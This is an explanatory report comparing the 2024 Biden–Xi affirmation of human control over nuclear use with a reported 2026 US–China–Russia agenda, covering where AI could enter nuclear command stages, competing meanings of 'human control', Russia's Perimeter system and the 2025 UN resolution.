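# Human control of nuclear weapons use: the 2026 US–China–Russia agenda on AI compared with the 2024 Biden–Xi statement

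## AI, nuclear command and the meaning of human control

Human control of nuclear weapons is the principle that a person, not a machine, decides whether to use them. US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed it in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Two years later, Xi met Biden's successor, Donald Trump, and Russian President Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, China. Their officials reportedly discussed the subject in the weeks before the summit, but the joint text of 19 November 2026 does not mention artificial intelligence (AI), so it neither builds on the Lima statement nor adds Russia to it.

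The Lima statement is a single sentence in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The 2026 material consists of a reported agenda, the Shenzhen declaration and a Trump–Xi understanding. The agenda comes from the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, which on 11 November cited anonymous sources on the topics that the three governments were negotiating for their summit, including the role of AI in controlling nuclear weapons. ИноСМИ's *Исторический договор* (2026) is a Russian translation of that story. The Shenzhen declaration is the four-point text that the leaders issued, available in full as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the Trump–Xi understanding to the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November, saying that the two presidents had agreed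 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, or "super intelligence" (SI), as Trump's administration prefers to call it. His account, which does not mention Putin, is reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send the order. American writers often add "communications" and shorten the term to NC3. The US version may consist of some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and they all support the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons.

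US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* lists as force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. The first two go on every day. It is easier to see where AI could enter by following the stages of a crisis in order: warning, assessment, options, decision, transmission of the order and delivery. Most of what follows relies on American sources because Russia and China publish much less.

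Warning of an attack begins with satellites that detect the heat of a rocket launch and radars that track objects in flight. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explain that the United States and Russia both require two independent methods of detection, known as dual phenomenology, to confirm an attack before they authorise retaliation. China appears to be developing a similar system, with infrared satellites that raise the alert and large radars that corroborate it. The obvious use for AI at this stage is to classify a signal as a missile, a space launch or noise. But if the same AI model interprets both the satellite data and the radar data, a single flaw could corrupt both reports, and the second check would then confirm very little.

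Officers must then work out whether the attack is real, who launched it, how big it is and where it is heading. AI can get through a great deal of material quickly, and the Institute for Security and Technology expects its use here to grow for that reason (*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, 2025). The Federation of American Scientists expects AI's role to grow first in early-warning sensors and decision support, which covers any system that sorts data, assesses threats or proposes options for the person who decides (*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*). The hazards it lists include automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine's output over their own judgement; hallucination, where a model produces false output that looks sound; and software flaws that an attacker could exploit.

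Staff then present the leader with response options. They draft most plans long in advance but can revise targets during a crisis, a practice called adaptive targeting. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, sensibly treat strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting as subsystems of one apparatus, since an early error carries through to the end. An AI model could match weapons to targets, estimate casualties or rank the options. The person or model that draws up the list has a good deal of influence over the president's choice, even if the president chooses freely.

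The decision itself is the shortest stage, and it is the one the Lima statement is about. A machine could make the decision only if a state built a system that launches automatically under set conditions. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US Air Force and Space Force officers on a 2025 panel insisted that a machine alone will never decide to use nuclear weapons.

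The same officers were keener on using AI to transmit orders. An order has to reach submarines, bombers and missile crews quickly, securely and perhaps over damaged networks, and AI could choose the route or detect an intrusion. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, interviewed analysts about AI in the US nuclear chain of command. They said that cybersecurity for these systems is one area where work has continued, and that nuclear uses of AI are for now "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

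Delivery is the flight or voyage of the weapon to its target. Many discussions of human control stop before this point because the human choice has already been made, but that reasoning is weaker for weapons that stay under way for a long time. In October 2025 Russia tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed 14,000 kilometres and about 15 hours. Kristensen and Korda think it is probably several years from deployment. On a flight that long, onboard software would have hours to navigate and react after a person has given the order, and whether anyone could recall the weapon matters more than it does for a ballistic missile that lands in half an hour.

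Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI and machine learning now contribute to developing and running many command-and-control systems. They write that the main uses are assumed to be in support: predicting when equipment will need maintenance, simulators for training, and routine monitoring of forces. They believe AI has mostly not entered the high-risk areas of launch authority, targeting and crisis decision support. The support uses are assumed rather than confirmed because all nine nuclear-armed states keep these systems secret and no outsider can inspect them.

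### Three readings of "human control"

The phrase can mean at least three different things, and a government could sincerely accept one while rejecting another.

On the narrowest reading, human control means that no nuclear weapon is used unless a person with the authority to order its use has done so. This condition is met regardless of what information that person saw beforehand or which machine prepared it.

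A more demanding reading requires a human to be involved in every step critical to that decision. These steps include warning, assessment and the preparation of options, and arguably transmission, if "critical" covers carrying out the decision as well as reaching it. The requirement also depends on what counts as involvement. The officers in TWZ's account spoke of keeping humans "in or at least on the loop". A system with a human in the loop waits until the person acts, while a system with a human on the loop proceeds by itself as the person watches and may intervene.

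The strictest reading is that no AI operates anywhere in the chain.

In a hypothetical case, a satellite registers a hot spot over the ocean, and a trained model labels it a missile from a submarine. Officers forward the label. The president sees it alongside three responses ranked by a second model, and orders a strike. On the narrowest reading, humans kept control because the president gave the order. On the middle reading, the answer depends on details that no one outside the command post would know, such as whether an officer looked at the underlying data and had time to disagree. On the strictest reading, the state broke its commitment when it installed the first model.

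The strictest reading is therefore hard to reconcile with present practice. The Institute for Security and Technology says automation and AI have been integral to nuclear weapons operations for decades, so banning all of it would mean removing equipment that these states already rely on and arguing over which older software counts as AI. The narrowest reading would require nothing of the United States that its officers do not already profess. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, who ran arms control policy at the White House under Biden, discusses why the US–China agreement is only a starting point, and whether better data and decision support lower the risk of nuclear war or just make escalation faster and harder to follow. Those questions concern the earlier stages, which the narrowest reading does not cover.

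The nuclear powers also lack a shared vocabulary. SIPRI (2026) tried to identify where China, India and the United States may be applying "meaningful control", "human judgement" and "human control" in their nuclear systems. Official positions were so unclear that it had to rely on technical journals, media and industry reports. Two governments that both affirm "human control" may mean different stages, and the affirmation alone gives outsiders no way to check. A later section covers verification, warning times and false alarms.

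### What kind of promise

The form of a commitment also matters, because the events of 2024 and 2026 took different forms.

An official's remarks are the weakest basis for holding China to a commitment. Bessent's interview is evidence of some exchange between Trump and Xi, but it contains no agreed wording.

A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting. The other side need not have agreed to it, and it creates no legal duty, but it puts the government on record, which makes a later reversal somewhat embarrassing. The Biden–Xi meeting in Lima was recorded this way. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the point on nuclear use would appear in the readout. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that China's own summary echoed the point. Two matching summaries are better evidence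 of agreement than one, but each government can still interpret its own.

In a joint statement the parties agree to the same wording, which removes disputes over who agreed to what, though the obligation normally remains political. In January 2022 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) jointly affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", wording first endorsed by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The statement survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began soon afterwards, but Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow, as the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) recounts.

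"Declaration" is mostly a grander title for a joint statement. Under international law, whether a document is binding depends on whether the states intended to be bound, not on its title. Unlike the Lima statement, the Shenzhen declaration has wording agreed by the three leaders, including a promise of a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It sets no deadlines or procedures.

A treaty legally binds its parties once it is in force, and it can require them to count their weapons, report data and admit inspectors. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian strategic weapons, required both sides to declare data about their forces. It expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and Kristensen and Korda note that its expiry ended this source of official figures. There are no reports that the 2026 talks include a treaty on AI in nuclear command and control. The UN General Assembly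 adopted its first resolution on the risks of such AI in 2025, but Assembly resolutions of this kind are only recommendations.

So Shenzhen produced the stronger form with no AI in it, and Lima the weaker form with the sentence on human control.

### The three arsenals

These are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The stockpile also includes stored warheads that a state could still use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

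| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Retired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 620 | none | 620 |

The numbers are approximate. The head of US Strategic Command put Russia's stockpile at about 4,600 warheads in March 2026, and the Chinese figure of 34 deployed warheads is especially uncertain. But the proportions are clear enough to show that Russia's absence from Lima left out about half of the three countries' usable warheads. The United States and China together had about 4,320. With Russia the total would have been about 8,720, or nearly nine-tenths of the world's stockpile.

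The three countries also keep their warheads at different levels of readiness. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. For these forces, a machine's reading of a warning signal could matter within minutes. China stores most of its warheads away from their launchers. It is also expanding its arsenal faster than any other nuclear power, although even 1,000 Chinese warheads by 2030 would be only about a quarter of the current Russian or US stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

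### Timeline, November 2024 to November 2026

- **16 November 2024:** Biden and Xi affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in Lima.
- **19 November 2024:** Russia updates its nuclear doctrine and appears to widen the circumstances in which it could use nuclear weapons, in Kristensen and Korda's assessment.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump succeeds Biden as US president.
- **Late 2025:** The UN General Assembly adopts its first resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.
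- **February 2026:** New START expires.
- **22 May 2026:** The NPT review conference closes without an outcome document, the third in a row to do so, as SIPRI notes.
- **July 2026:** China tests a submarine-launched missile and draws sharp criticism for not notifying other countries, according to the report that ИноСМИ translated.
- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi discuss super intelligence, according to the same report.
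- **11 November 2026:** The *South China Morning Post* publishes the reported agenda, which the Russian press picks up the same day in Коммерсантъ's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026).
- **13 November 2026:** News appears that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio has raised the three-way meeting with Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi by telephone, in The Star's *Rubio raises US-China-Russia trilateral in phone call with Wang* (2026).
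- **19 November 2026:** Xi, Putin and Trump meet in Shenzhen and issue their declaration.
- **20 November 2026:** Bessent describes the Trump–Xi understanding on CNBC.

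## The Biden–Xi statement in Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Trump had won the US election eleven days earlier and would take office in nine weeks, so both sides expected this to be the two presidents' last meeting. They discussed the drug trade, Taiwan, the South China Sea and the North Korean troops who had joined Russia's war against Ukraine. The commitment on nuclear weapons is one sentence in the long account that each government published afterward.

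### The wording in English and Chinese

According to the White House, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This sentence does not mention AI and is connected with it only through the sentences on either side. The one before is about the risks of AI systems, AI safety and international cooperation. In the one after, the leaders stress that countries should develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

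China published two English accounts on 17 November. The first, timestamped 08:28, is the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024). Its sentence on nuclear weapons matches the American one, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it. The surrounding passage omits the risks of AI and military AI. A spokesperson covered both about three and a half hours later in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which follows the American passage almost clause by clause.

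| Point | White House readout | Chinese readout, 08:28 | Chinese overview, 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks and AI safety | affirmed | absent | affirmed |
| International cooperation and "AI for good" | affirmed | affirmed | affirmed |
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | affirmed | stressed | affirmed |
| Caution in developing military AI | stressed | absent | stressed |

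It is unclear why the first Chinese version, which kept the sentence on nuclear weapons, was shorter. The word "responsible" may have been a factor. A year earlier, Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) that China often resists endorsing "responsible" military practices because it considers the term politically charged and vague. But the spokesperson used the word by lunchtime, so the resistance cannot have been very firm. The text may instead have been cut for length, since most of it summarizes Xi's own remarks, including seven lessons for US–China relations.

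The Chinese-language account, which Han and Yang filed from Lima for the state news agency Xinhua, uses the phrase 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定. It combines "should maintain" (应维持), "controlled by humans" (由人类控制) and "the decision on the use of nuclear weapons" (核武器使用的决定). The phrase could mean either that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons or that the two countries should uphold a decision to have humans control nuclear use. The ministry's English follows the first reading. No Chinese verb here corresponds to "stressed", so the difference between "stressed" and "affirmed" in the English versions is probably a translator's choice and not a diplomatic signal.

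The Chinese wording ties the commitment more closely to AI than the American wording does. In the Chinese text, the commitment is the last clause of a sentence that opens with the two countries' dialogue on "AI governance", whereas the White House put it in a separate sentence. Xinhua's short English item *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) goes further, reporting that the leaders called for "human control, instead of AI". Western news agencies also contrasted humans with AI, as in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

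Neither government's full readout contains that contrast. Read literally, the sentence that appears in both is a little broader than the headlines, because it would also rule out a launch by a simple automatic device that isn't AI.

### What the sentence leaves open

Biden and Xi did not sign or issue a common text. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the American readout would present the point "as an agreement", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). But the White House used a weaker verb, "affirm", and leaders can affirm a need without committing to act on it. Both governments also believe they already have human control, so neither had to change its equipment or procedures to "maintain" it.

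The readouts do not define the important terms, including what counts as control and where the decision begins and ends. On the natural reading, the commitment requires only that a person make the final choice, and does not cover warning or decision support.

It also gives neither country a way to check on the other. There is no exchange of data and no undertaking even to describe how each side's system works. (Whether anyone could verify such a pledge is a harder question, and it would arise with a much longer text too.)

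The two presidents also did not arrange any further talks on the subject. The American readout has a general passage on keeping diplomatic and military channels open, but it sets no date and names no officials to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. In this respect Lima produced less than the previous summit, which had led to a meeting of experts. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (2024) noted that it was unclear whether any talks or action would follow.

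The commitment does not mention other nuclear powers, and Biden and Xi did not call on Russia, Britain or France to join them. The American readout mentions Russia only in complaints about its war in Ukraine and China's help to its defence industry.

### The formula of 2022

The idea of keeping nuclear weapons use under human control was more than two years old by November 2024, and the original version was broader. On 29 July 2022, shortly before a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). This was one of nine points on reducing nuclear risks, and the three governments described it as long-standing policy. The US Department of Defense's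 *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) made the same promise for the United States alone, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, while the older formula also covers the stages before and after it, mainly through the words "informing" and "executing". Each government still decides for itself which actions are "critical", which weakens the older formula, but the wording at least gives an outsider grounds to ask about those other stages.

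So the United States affirmed less in Lima than it had already promised in public. China's participation was new, and MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) described Lima as the first time China had made such a statement.

The United States had first tried to turn the 2022 formula into an international norm. In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the State Department released a political declaration on the military use of AI. Its nuclear clause, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, repeats the formula and applies it to "States" in general. No other country publicly signed that version, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

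By November 2023 the declaration had 45 backers besides the United States, but it no longer had a nuclear clause. Bonnie Jenkins, then the senior US official for arms control, said many governments had welcomed the clause, but consultations had shown that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion", Breaking Defense reported. The State Department removed the clause so that it "did not become a stumbling block". Jenkins did not name the governments that had trouble with it. CNAS wanted the United States to keep adding signatories and to rebuild agreement on the nuclear clause.

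The State Department then urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. On 2 May 2024 Paul Dean, one of its arms control officials, told reporters that the United States, Britain and France had committed themselves to human control. He added, "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation" (Torode, 2024, *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*, Reuters). Dean thought such a statement would be especially welcome from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises.

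In Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons*, Dean describes the commitment as a promise that the decision to use nuclear weapons "would only be made by a human being". That leaves out the actions that inform and execute the decision. Dean was speaking to journalists and may have been keeping it short. Still, a government that wanted to make "a similar statement" while committing to as little as possible could now copy an American official's wording, and what China affirmed six months later is close to it. Dean had also asked Russia for a statement, but of the two countries, only China made one in Lima.

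### From Woodside to Lima

An agreement had seemed close a year earlier. In November 2023, days before Biden and Xi were due to meet near San Francisco, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* (Patrick, Magnier and Wang, *South China Morning Post*) reported that the two leaders were "poised to pledge" a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. The article cited two anonymous sources. Breaking Defense reported that experts doubted the word "ban", because neither country had shown any willingness to accept binding limits on its use of AI.

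The meeting, at the Filoli estate in Woodside on 15 November 2023, produced no such pledge. Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, and the White House readout refers to the risks of "advanced AI systems" in general. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called it "a modest deliverable" and noted that the Chinese statement was vaguer than the American one. The newspaper's sources were wrong about 2023 and half right about 2024, when the part on nuclear weapons appeared in a weaker form and the part on autonomous weapons did not appear. This record matters because the agenda reported in November 2026 comes from the same newspaper, which again cited anonymous sources.

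The talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). China sent officials from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry, which probably means that the meeting was never meant to be a negotiation on nuclear command. The American statement does not mention nuclear weapons. The day before the talks, a US spokesperson declined to confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority (Liang and Kuramitsu, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*, 2024).

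Both governments described the exchange politely, with Newsday quoting Beijing as calling it in-depth, professional and constructive. But the Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about US limits on exports of the computer hardware that AI research needs. Neither government announced a second round.

Talks on nuclear weapons themselves were going worse. At a meeting in November 2023, American officials had proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and take steps to avoid clashes in space. Jenkins told a Senate committee in May 2024 that China had given no "substantive response" and had declined another meeting. China's priority was a treaty in which the largest nuclear powers would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against one another, and in February 2024 it had urged them to negotiate one. Jenkins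 questioned how China's no-first-use policy fitted with the rapid growth of its arsenal.

On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a spokesperson for the Chinese Foreign Ministry, announced that China was putting off any new round of arms control consultations, and blamed US arms sales to Taiwan.

In September 2024, two months before the Lima statement, South Korea hosted a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. About 60 of the 100 countries present adopted its non-binding "Blueprint for Action", but China did not sign it. The document included a pledge to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" connected with decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

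China therefore went from declining one text on human control to affirming another in about two months. When a reporter in Lima asked how that had happened, Sullivan said it was a question for Beijing. When another reporter asked again, he said that the two countries had not reached this agreement at Woodside but had now, and left the press "to fill in the gaps".

There are several possible reasons why China accepted the Lima statement but not the Seoul pledge. The Seoul pledge follows the 2022 formula, which also covers warning and the transmission of orders, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government that was building AI into its early-warning system, or wanted to be free to, could consistently refuse the first and accept the second. The rest of the Blueprint dealt with military AI in general, and China may have objected to some other part of it.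 Who was asking may also have mattered. Zhao thought in 2023 that Chinese diplomacy on military AI was mainly about counterbalancing American efforts to set the rules, and the Seoul summit had "responsible" in its name. In Lima, Xi met the American president as an equal and did not have to endorse a text that other countries had written.

The difference in wording seems the best of these explanations, because anyone can see it. But it does not prove a motive, since refusing to sign a long document is poor evidence of an objection to any single clause.

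### Was it worth anything?

The obvious criticism of the Lima statement is that it required neither country to change its plans, since neither intended to let a machine launch its nuclear weapons. Asked how imminent the danger was, Sullivan more or less conceded this, answering that nobody had been about to hand over control to AI. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, had said in advance that any deal with China on AI would be "low-hanging fruit", and that even "the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI away from the launch decision. The statement also gave each side very little information about the other's intentions, because a government that secretly planned to automate its launch decision in 2035 could have affirmed the same sentence in 2024.

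The only American request on nuclear risk that China met required no action, which supports the critics. The United States had also asked for launch notifications and a crisis hotline, which would have required officers to act on particular days in ways the other side could observe. Neither appears in the Lima readouts.

Sullivan defended the statement by saying that "you need to start somewhere". Washington and Beijing had never before affirmed this principle together, and he thought it gave them a foundation for work on both nuclear risk and AI safety. He saw a long-term danger in two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI being unable to agree "on basically anything" in either field. The Lima statement was a form of risk reduction, which is about avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. Sullivan distinguished this from arms control, which deals with the number and location of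 weapons.

The argument about time has some merit. If AI systems come to read warning data faster and more accurately than officers can, the temptation to let them act on it will grow, and a government that has publicly committed to human control will find that step harder to defend. Such a commitment is easiest to get while nobody wants to break it, and one that was easy to make in 2024 may not stay easy. But the pressure will probably come first in warning and in the preparation of options, which the sentence does not cover.

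Supporters can also point out that agreement on this principle had been harder to get than it looked. The State Department had to drop its nuclear clause in 2023 to attract signatories, and China declined to sign in Seoul. If accepting the principle required no concession, so many governments would probably not have hesitated. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* called Lima "a big victory" for Biden on roughly these grounds, citing reports that China had resisted any nuclear arms talks for months.

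China's earlier reluctance to affirm human control proves less than it seems to, because governments often turn down harmless texts. In 2023 Austria proposed a UN resolution on autonomous weapons that did little more than ask the secretary-general to collect countries' views and write a report. It passed by 164 votes to five, with Russia against and China among the eight abstentions. One reason, Zhao and others told Breaking Defense, was that both countries preferred a UN group in Geneva that works by consensus, where each has a veto. China's reluctance on human control may also have had little to do with the principle itself. If so, it shows that getting Xi to affirm the principle was difficult, which is a diplomatic achievement, but not that the principle restrains China.

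Disagreements about the statement are often about what political promises are for. Catherine Connolly of the campaign group Stop Killer Robots argued in 2023, about autonomous weapons in general, that guidelines and political declarations are not enough and that states need binding law. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought that binding law was "not in the cards" but that countries could make progress on norms if enough of them took part. The Lima statement fails Connolly's standard because it is not binding, but it has some value by Lewis's, although only two countries took part.

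The critics are mostly right about 2024. The statement changed nothing that either military was doing or, as far as anyone knows, planning. But it put China on record, in its own words and in both languages, in favour of a principle it had not endorsed before, and it gave later negotiators a sentence to start from. Sullivan's claim that it was a foundation could only be judged by what others did with it, and the two governments had scheduled nothing to follow it. He told reporters that whether China took further steps was up to China. When one of them asked whether there was any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement on AI, Sullivan said, "No, obviously not," and added that the new administration would make its own decisions.

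## Russia's position on AI in nuclear command

In May 2024, the State Department asked both Russia and China to pledge human control of nuclear weapons use. China affirmed a version of that pledge in Lima six months later. Russia is not known to have replied, and it apparently made no comparable statement about its own nuclear weapons until the spring of 2026. In the meantime, it voted against a UN resolution that urged nuclear powers to make one.

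The closest Russia came to a reply was in June 2024, when Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov was asked at a Moscow conference whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of AI competition. Reuters' *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era* reports that he said it could, because of its progress in nuclear deterrence. His answer addressed whether Russia's weapons will still deter an enemy, but not who, or what, would decide to fire them.

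### The president's decision

Russia's Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence give the president the decision to use nuclear weapons. Putin updated the document three days after Biden and Xi met in Lima, but the 2020 version had the same rule, so the rule was not a response to their statement. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Russian Federation*, the update widened the list of circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons.

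Russia's rule that the president decides on nuclear use requires human control in one sense, because the president is a person. But its main purpose is to settle which person decides, and to keep generals and allies from doing so. The United States has a similar rule and still thought it worth promising, in 2022, to keep humans involved in the steps before and after the decision.

Russia's nuclear doctrine lists reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at Russia or its allies among the circumstances in which it could use nuclear weapons. The president would then have only minutes to decide, based on a warning, and the doctrine does not specify how far software may be used to judge whether that warning is "reliable". It also has no public provision for what happens if the president is dead, the situation for which the Soviet Union built Perimeter.

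### Perimeter

Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, was designed to guarantee retaliation after a decapitating strike, one that kills a country's leaders and cuts their links to the nuclear forces. It went on duty in the mid-1980s. Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, brought it to wide attention in 1993. Much of the detail since then comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, and from the journalist David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), for which Yarynich was a source.

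Their accounts give roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on. In peacetime it lies dormant.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and shocks in the ground.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, it takes this to mean that someone with authority is alive, and goes no further.
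4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deeply buried bunker.
5. If the officers proceed, they fire command rockets. These carry radio transmitters in place of warheads, and as they fly they broadcast launch orders to the missiles that have survived.

People act at two points, when the leadership switches the system on and when the officers in the bunker launch the rockets. Between the two, a machine determines that the country has been hit and that its leaders are out of reach. Hoffman writes that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version, without the officers, but that it was rejected. The officers are the weak point in this human control, because they would be underground and cut off, with a machine indicating that the conditions for launch had been met. It is unknown whether they would feel free to refuse.

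Yarynich thought that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely because a leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance. His argument is reasonable if the sensors work and the leader trusts them. By the same argument, automating part of the chain can give a human more time to decide, so automation and human control are not always opposed.

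All of this comes from the testimony of a few people about a system of the 1980s, and there is no official technical description to check it against. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a newspaper that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. His statement does not establish whether the system still follows the same steps or whether officers still sit in the bunker. Former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand during an online quarrel with Trump in July 2025, but his taunt is poor evidence of how the system works. There is no public evidence that the system uses AI, and the version Yarynich described would not have needed it, since it followed a few fixed conditions.

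Perimeter would still fall under the Lima sentence, which is not limited to AI. If the officers are there and can refuse, the system probably meets the narrowest definition of human control, although they would receive their authority through a machine that had determined everyone above them was gone. It fails to meet even that definition if the officers have been removed. Russia could therefore expect questions about Perimeter if it signed the Lima sentence, but no Russian official is known to have given this as a reason for not joining.

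### The General Assembly resolution of 2025

Russia first had to take a public position on AI in nuclear command in the autumn of 2025, when Mexico brought a draft resolution to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Mexico had been consulting other governments on the text since July. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Assembly "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems use AI. It also urges nuclear powers that have not yet done so to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to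 explain, voluntarily and within the limits of national security, how they put this into practice. It calls for work on common understandings and confidence-building measures, and it put the subject on its agenda for 2026. None of this is binding, despite the word "demands".

In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of the Lima affirmation by China and the United States, urges "other similar explicit declarations", and notes the broader commitment of France and Britain. Russia is the only one of the five NPT nuclear powers missing from this list, so the request to those that "have not yet done so" applied most clearly to Russia.

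The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Russia voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations, 2025). China abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute.

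| State | Vote | Reason given | Earlier statement on human control of nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | Premature; key terms undefined; nuclear powers should discuss it first | None known |
| United States | Against | Too little on the benefits of AI | The 2022 commitment and Lima |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear powers | Lima |

Russia explained its position on 30 October, the day before the committee voted. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record of the English interpretation, shows the Russian delegate raising three objections. First, the delegate said it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear systems from the rest of strategic stability, the wider balance meant to keep nuclear powers from attacking one another. Second, the matter was so sensitive that the discussion belonged "primarily among states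 possessing nuclear weapons". Third, the initiative was premature because governments had not agreed on definitions of AI or human control, so any declarations or commitments in this field would be speculative and open to varied interpretations.

The last objection, that "human control" has no agreed definition, is a good one, and it applies to the Lima statement, in which Biden and Xi left the term undefined. But it is also convenient, because governments have argued for more than a decade over what human control of autonomous weapons means, and one that waits for an agreed definition may never have to promise anything. China, France, Britain and the United States made their commitments without one.

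The United States had a different reason. In a joint statement, France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), the United States, Britain and France object that the text does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They also repeat their 2022 wording on human control. So Trump's officials voted against a resolution demanding human control, but in explaining that vote they renewed a broader promise than the one Biden had made in Lima.

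The United States was probably objecting in part to UN involvement in AI as such. At the same session, it voted against a more general resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US delegation's worry about "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Only five countries, including the United States and Russia, voted against the general resolution, and five abstained. China was in neither group.

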